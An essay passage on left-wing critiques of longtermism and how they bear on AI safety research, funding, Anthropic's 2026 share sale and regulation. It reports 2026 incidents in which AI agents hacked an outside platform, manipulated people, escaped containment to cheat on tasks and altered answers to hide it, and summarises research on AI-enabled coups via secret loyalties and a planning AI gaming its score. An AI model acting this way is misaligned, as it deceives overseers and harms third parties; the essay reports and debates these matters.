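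The acronym also hides how much these people disagree. The Extropians wanted to build everything as fast as possible. Someone can accept the calculation with 10¹⁴ ordinary human lives but reject uploaded minds and cosmic engineering. According to *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), some critics use TESCREAL to deny the moral and intellectual legitimacy of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A field's bad origins can't settle whether it is legitimate. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed modern statistics partly in the service of eugenics, but researchers now use statistics to expose racial bias in algorithms.

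### Crary on moral cover

The philosopher Alice Crary (2026) argues in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* that longtermist ideas came before effective altruism. MacAskill and his colleague Toby Ord present longtermism as a later development of effective altruism, which began with global poverty. Crary says the ideas first circulated on transhumanist mailing lists, Bostrom translated them into academic philosophy, and Ord and MacAskill then wrote well-known books that left transhumanism out. Meanwhile, technology billionaires paid for the institutes. The Future of Life Institute received $14 million from Musk and, in 2021, $650 million from the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin. Crary thinks the donors get respectability in return, because they can call the race to AGI philanthropy and treat the harm their companies do now as a detail.

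Menhard's own example of the Future of Life Institute complicates this argument. As she recalls in *An odd and peculiar ideology*, the institute published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in the development of new AI models. If Musk and Buterin funded the institute to give the industry cover, it still campaigned against the industry's plans.

Crary objects that longtermists compare amounts of wellbeing from an abstract standpoint that leaves out the history of an injustice, a moral criticism that doesn't depend on who funded whom. Suppose two districts lose equally many children to malaria, and one of them is poor because a mining company took its land. The districts look the same in a calculation of lives saved per dollar, although the company owes something to only one of them. This is a gap in the method, but it doesn't show that preventing extinction is unimportant, and people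 can demand compensation from the company while also funding work on pandemics.

She also points out that total utilitarianism leads to the "Repugnant Conclusion", that a huge population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Longtermists know the problem, and Greaves and MacAskill say their case doesn't require total utilitarianism. The objection therefore applies only to longtermists who rely on that view.

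### Function and truth

Longtermism could be true even if Schnetker were right about everything it does for technology companies. Vaccine makers, for example, profit from the belief that vaccines work, and that belief is true. Showing that longtermism is false requires arguments against its premises, and philosophers have offered several.

Karri Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism depends on a contested view about adding up benefits to different people. If $1 billion improves each future person's prospects by 1 in 100,000, each has only a weak claim to the money, while a child who will die without a bednet has a very strong one. Anyone who thinks that many weak claims cannot outweigh a strong one has a reason to buy the bednets, however many future people there are. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a different objection, pointing out that doubts about existential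 risk from AI would weaken the case for longtermism and make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes.

Still, the critics have a good reply to the charge that they confuse function with truth. The longtermist calculation depends on guesses. In the smallest scenario, if $1 billion lowers extinction risk by 1 in 100,000, spending it on AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as spending it on bednets. If it lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion, bednets do 25 times as much good. No experiment can distinguish between these two estimates, so the result depends heavily on who makes the guess and who pays them. The essay in Umbau similarly complains that such probabilities look objective but can reflect the views of whoever supplies them. Readers of a drug trial ask who funded it for the same reason, and the answer may lead them to trust the result less without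 making it false. Interests can also push the guess in either direction, because an AI company may gain from seeming powerful or from seeming safe.

The critics' case is strongest where longtermism directs money and power. Torres told Midlane that it gives billionaires an excuse to ignore the 700 million people in extreme poverty. Nicholas Beckstead, an early longtermist, wrote in his 2013 dissertation that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because richer people do more for innovation and growth. Beckstead later ran the FTX Future Fund, which gave away more than $100 million in 2022 before its backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed. In 2023 a jury convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

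Bankman-Fried told an interviewer in 2022 that he would accept a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying this one, and that he would keep taking it. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%, but after ten rounds the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 840. Bostrom's advice to minimise existential risk rules out such a bet, but someone who simply maximises expected value would take it. Bankman-Fried reasoned this way, and for a while he controlled billions of dollars.

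Torres also fears that believers in a future utopia might use violence to reach it, and told Menhard that the ingredients of earlier utopian terror are "right at the core of longtermism". Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk, have a milder worry that people might use risk prevention to justify violence or restrict freedom. They want democratic limits on those who work to prevent such risks. They note that only a minority of people hold utilitarian or transhumanist views, which makes it hard to justify letting a small, well-funded group decide which dangers matter most.

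Longtermists can accept such limits more easily if their doctrine is modest. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish a minimal version, in which a few neglected risks deserve much more money and talent, from an expansive one, in which the far future determines the value of nearly every choice for decades to come. A parliament could adopt the minimal version as one item in its budget and drop it after the next election. Under the expansive version, voters who cared more about rents or hospitals than the far future would almost always be mistaken, and a government that believed this would have little reason to listen to them.

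## Where the left critique and AI safety research disagree and agree

Refuting longtermism would not settle the left's disagreement with AI safety research. An AI system that escaped human control could kill people alive today, which is reason enough to want to prevent it without considering future generations. The remaining disagreement is about politics, and researchers can test parts of it.

### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

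Some critics outside the left also complain about distraction. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already doing damage. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin and Zurich that investigates how automated systems affect people, has since made the case in more detail. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), Loi, Müller and Spielkamp accept that future people matter and that powerful AI carries long-term risks, but they object to how longtermists and technology companies reason about those risks. They argue that both groups treat AGI as inevitable, so the public gets to discuss how to align it but not whether anyone should build it. Like the Umbau essay, they complain that expected-value calculations make guesses look objective, and they add that these calculations leave out dignity and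 rights, which nobody can convert into a number of lives. They also argue that because everybody opposes extinction, a politician who talks about it looks neutral and can avoid harder conflicts over who profits from AI and who loses.

The charge of fatalism doesn't fit the people who campaign for a halt to AI research, since they think someone can stop it. Loi and colleagues have a better argument about which dangers get attention. Human rights violations can weaken democracies, weakened democracies may fail to cooperate, and humanity may then be unable to deal with a real threat to its survival. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as an AI that pursues the wrong goals, and suspect that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model. They admit that this suspicion needs empirical research. But they go too far in saying that dialogue is impossible while longtermists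 keep their method, because an expected-value calculation can include the collapse of democracy as easily as a rogue AI, given a guess at its probability.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim that talk of existential risk draws public attention away from AI's immediate harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how much those outcomes would matter.

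The stories about extinction did make people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second rise could be due to chance. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. The larger third experiment found no such drop. People in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

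In a modest conclusion quoted by the University of Zurich, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Her participants read a few headlines and answered immediately, so the experiments can't show the effect of reading such headlines for years. They also can't settle the argument about money and lawmaking, because a participant can report more concern about both extinction and discriminatory hiring software, while foundations and legislative committees have to divide limited money and time between them.

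Loi and colleagues do have some evidence on money and lawmaking. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of effective altruism, had put $336 million into AI safety research. Its fellowship programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's forums on AI policy. This proves that the foundation had access to lawmakers, but not that the access changed any law. Only one of the nine forums dealt with alignment and doomsday scenarios, and the senators' roadmap of May 2024 is best known for its proposal to spend $32 billion a year on AI innovation, which suggests that industry had more success than effective altruists. The European Union's AI Act, also passed in 2024, restricts AI in hiring and policing and makes developers of the most capable models assess large-scale risks, so legislators can address both kinds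 of harm in one law.

Warnings of extinction may also be too weak to distract many people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such warnings have not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Their message tests with 1,063 respondents supported talking instead about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, about a hundred people protested in the rain outside its offices, according to AFP's *‘We don’t want to die’* (2026). Safety campaigners who want larger protests therefore have a practical reason to take up the left's concerns.

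### Do the warnings serve AI companies?

AlgorithmWatch also explains why companies might like to talk about extinction. If AI stays under control, profits continue, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to care about them. A warning about extinction therefore threatens no one's business, whereas proof that a product discriminates can cost a company money this year. But this overlooks what governments might do before then, such as banning the training of larger models, which would cost AI companies a great deal. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that loss of control has also come up in new lawsuits against AI companies.

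Anthropic is a good test of whether fear sells shares, because it has talked about danger more than most of its rivals. Its share sale on 19 November 2026, the largest ever, raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". This is the opposite of what one would expect if fear sold shares. Anthropic also listed its outspokenness among the risks to investors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company thought its public positions might lead to investigations or worse treatment in government contracts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has faced the complaint that leaders like him turn the public against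 AI. In a remark that Willison (2026) reposted, Amodei blamed a much older distrust of companies and governments.

Still, a warning can win over some people even if it puts off others. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that Anthropic concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected ordinary harms such as chatbot errors, while a "veneer of safety" helped to market the company. CounterPunch's *Putting the Calamity Makers in Charge* (2026), an article from the American left, warns against any company that wins praise for curing injuries its own products cause. One of Anthropic's replies to criticism would also work as advertising. Fortune (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and said that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety. According to City AM's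 *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry".

Part of the safety movement now makes the same accusation. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence warning about extinction, which Amodei and other company heads signed. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. It says the company warns about recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, while racing to build it first. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports two further charges, that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Mowshowitz's reading of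 the prospectus supports the charge about self-improvement, since he calls self-improvement the core of the business plan.

More than 1,000 people signed within a week. Émile Torres, who attacks longtermism as part of TESCREAL, appears on the same list as Nate Soares, president of the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, also signed, so the signatures don't imply a shared fear of AI. Some signatories run other AI companies and could gain if a competitor's reputation suffered. But Schnetker, who puts people who warn about AI in the same milieu as people who build it, would have to explain why so many of them called the company reckless just before its record share sale.

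Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to invent the methods behind today's AI, had already asked safety-minded researchers to quit the leading AI companies. In *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) argues that shareholders, profits and competition push these companies towards the next model, and that their safety teams are not slowing the race enough. A Marxist would explain the race in much the same way. Bengio also admits to years of motivated reasoning, believing what he needed to in order to continue the research he loved. This is close to what the left means by ideology, although his convenient belief was that the dangers were remote.

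He quotes Coxon on an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among staff who took the race for granted and tried only to make their own work safe. AlgorithmWatch had criticised the same fatalism, and Bengio rejects it too. Bengio has an interest in giving his advice, because LawZero, the non-profit he founded, needs researchers like the ones he asks to leave, but the advice makes little sense as publicity for the companies.

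### The incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 gave the warnings more support, whoever gains from them. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, acted against real people and computer systems outside the companies testing them. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) mentions hundreds of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic models that manipulated people on the internet. In September, Bengio told the UN Security Council that agents had broken out of containment to cheat on their tasks and had altered answers to hide the cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Twelve days earlier, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he had classed the incidents as misalignment.

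The system pursued a goal by means that its makers had forbidden, which safety researchers had predicted and many critics had treated as science fiction. This doesn't prove that an AI wants to rule or destroy anyone. Loi and colleagues contrasted AI's concrete harms today with "imagined catastrophes tomorrow". A year later, an AI attack on somebody else's servers was one of the concrete harms, which makes the two categories harder to separate.

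The left can reply that companies in a hurry were responsible for the tests. Anthropic's review, "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), supports both that reply and the safety researchers' case. The human mistake was a misconfiguration that connected models to the internet after testers had told them they were in a simulation. Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real. Benton, who worked on safety at Anthropic, blames competition for making every leading company spend too little on safety, and thinks Anthropic's incidents were less severe than OpenAI's partly because of luck.

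### The machine's goals and the machine's owners

Much alignment research takes the developers' intentions as given, while the left asks what they intend and who gave them the right to decide. Some safety researchers have also taken up the question of who decides. "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without any AI rebelling. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve in armies, and companies need workers and customers. This dependence gives ordinary people some power even where they have few formal rights. Each decision to replace people with AI may make sense to the person who makes it, but everyone else loses a little of that power.

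Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' wishes is not enough to keep governments responsive to citizens. If a state draws most of its revenue from a few AI companies and lets AI do most of the policing, it can ignore a general strike, because the strike no longer stops the economy or empties the treasury. Citizens still vote, but the companies can pay for the campaigns and shape what voters read. This can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing it.

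Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors used Marx's ideas to reach a similar conclusion in *Inhuman Power*, but the two accounts differ about the present. Kulveit and colleagues think that markets and states have served human interests fairly well because they needed people. A Marxist would say that they have always served some people at the expense of others, and that Rikap's intellectual monopolies already hold much of the power that humans are supposed to lose later. So someone who wants to preserve human influence over the economy will defend existing institutions, while someone who thinks most people never had much influence will want to replace them.

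Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford where MacAskill works, has studied a faster route to concentrated power. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone who wants to seize a state needs many helpers, who can refuse. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because commanders would not storm the Russian parliament. AI soldiers and officials might not refuse. A head of government could commission AI systems loyal only to him, or a developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later buys. A small group might also keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan a takeover. In each case, an obedient AI is more dangerous than one that sometimes refuses. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build systems that refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders look for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities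 among several institutions that can check one another.

This work weakens the charge that longtermists overlook threats to democracy. Loi and colleagues themselves note that MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse count AI-enabled autocracy among the great challenges ahead. Safety campaigners have also begun to document how companies use their power today. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) flagged military AI as an emerging present harm, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each retreated from earlier bans on military uses. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses Anthropic of trying to "consolidate power". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders will keep control through a special share and, together with employees, can overrule the trust meant to hold the company to its public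 mission.

### Regulation or social ownership

Left critics and AI safety researchers agree about concentrated power but not about remedies. Most safety researchers want better technical methods, outside testing and binding rules. Bengio compares the rules AI needs with controls on nuclear arms, and AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that he wants to govern AI through institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards. AlgorithmWatch wants similar measures but has different priorities. It develops assessments of how AI systems affect fundamental rights, and it found that chatbots' safeguards against misinformation often failed to recognise local candidates in German regional elections. None of these measures would change who owns the companies. Rikap wants publicly owned alternatives to the technology giants, and Groos would replace private control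 of investment with democratic planning.

The argument for changing ownership is that regulated companies still have the money and motive to weaken regulation. The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic, which was founded to be careful, of doing this, and Bengio doubts that governments will regulate enough in time. Social ownership would take even longer than regulation. Benton thinks AI systems smarter than any human may arrive within a couple of years, and no country has ever built the kind of planned economy Groos wants.

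A coup would also be easier to start from inside a state that owned the most capable AI, so public ownership would need the divided control that Forethought recommends. Democratic planning could also fail technically. If an AI ran the planning platform and was scored on whether people received what they ranked highly, it could raise its score by steering people to give high rankings to things that are easy to deliver. Public ownership of the system would not remove the need for engineers who could detect this.

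Bengio's examples lie between regulation and social ownership. He recalls the American offer of 1946 to place atomic weapons under an international authority, which would have owned or managed all dangerous atomic work. That is much closer to social ownership than to inspection. The plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first. LawZero has no shareholders, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, but their citizens get no vote on its research. Anthropic raised about 400 times that amount in its share sale.
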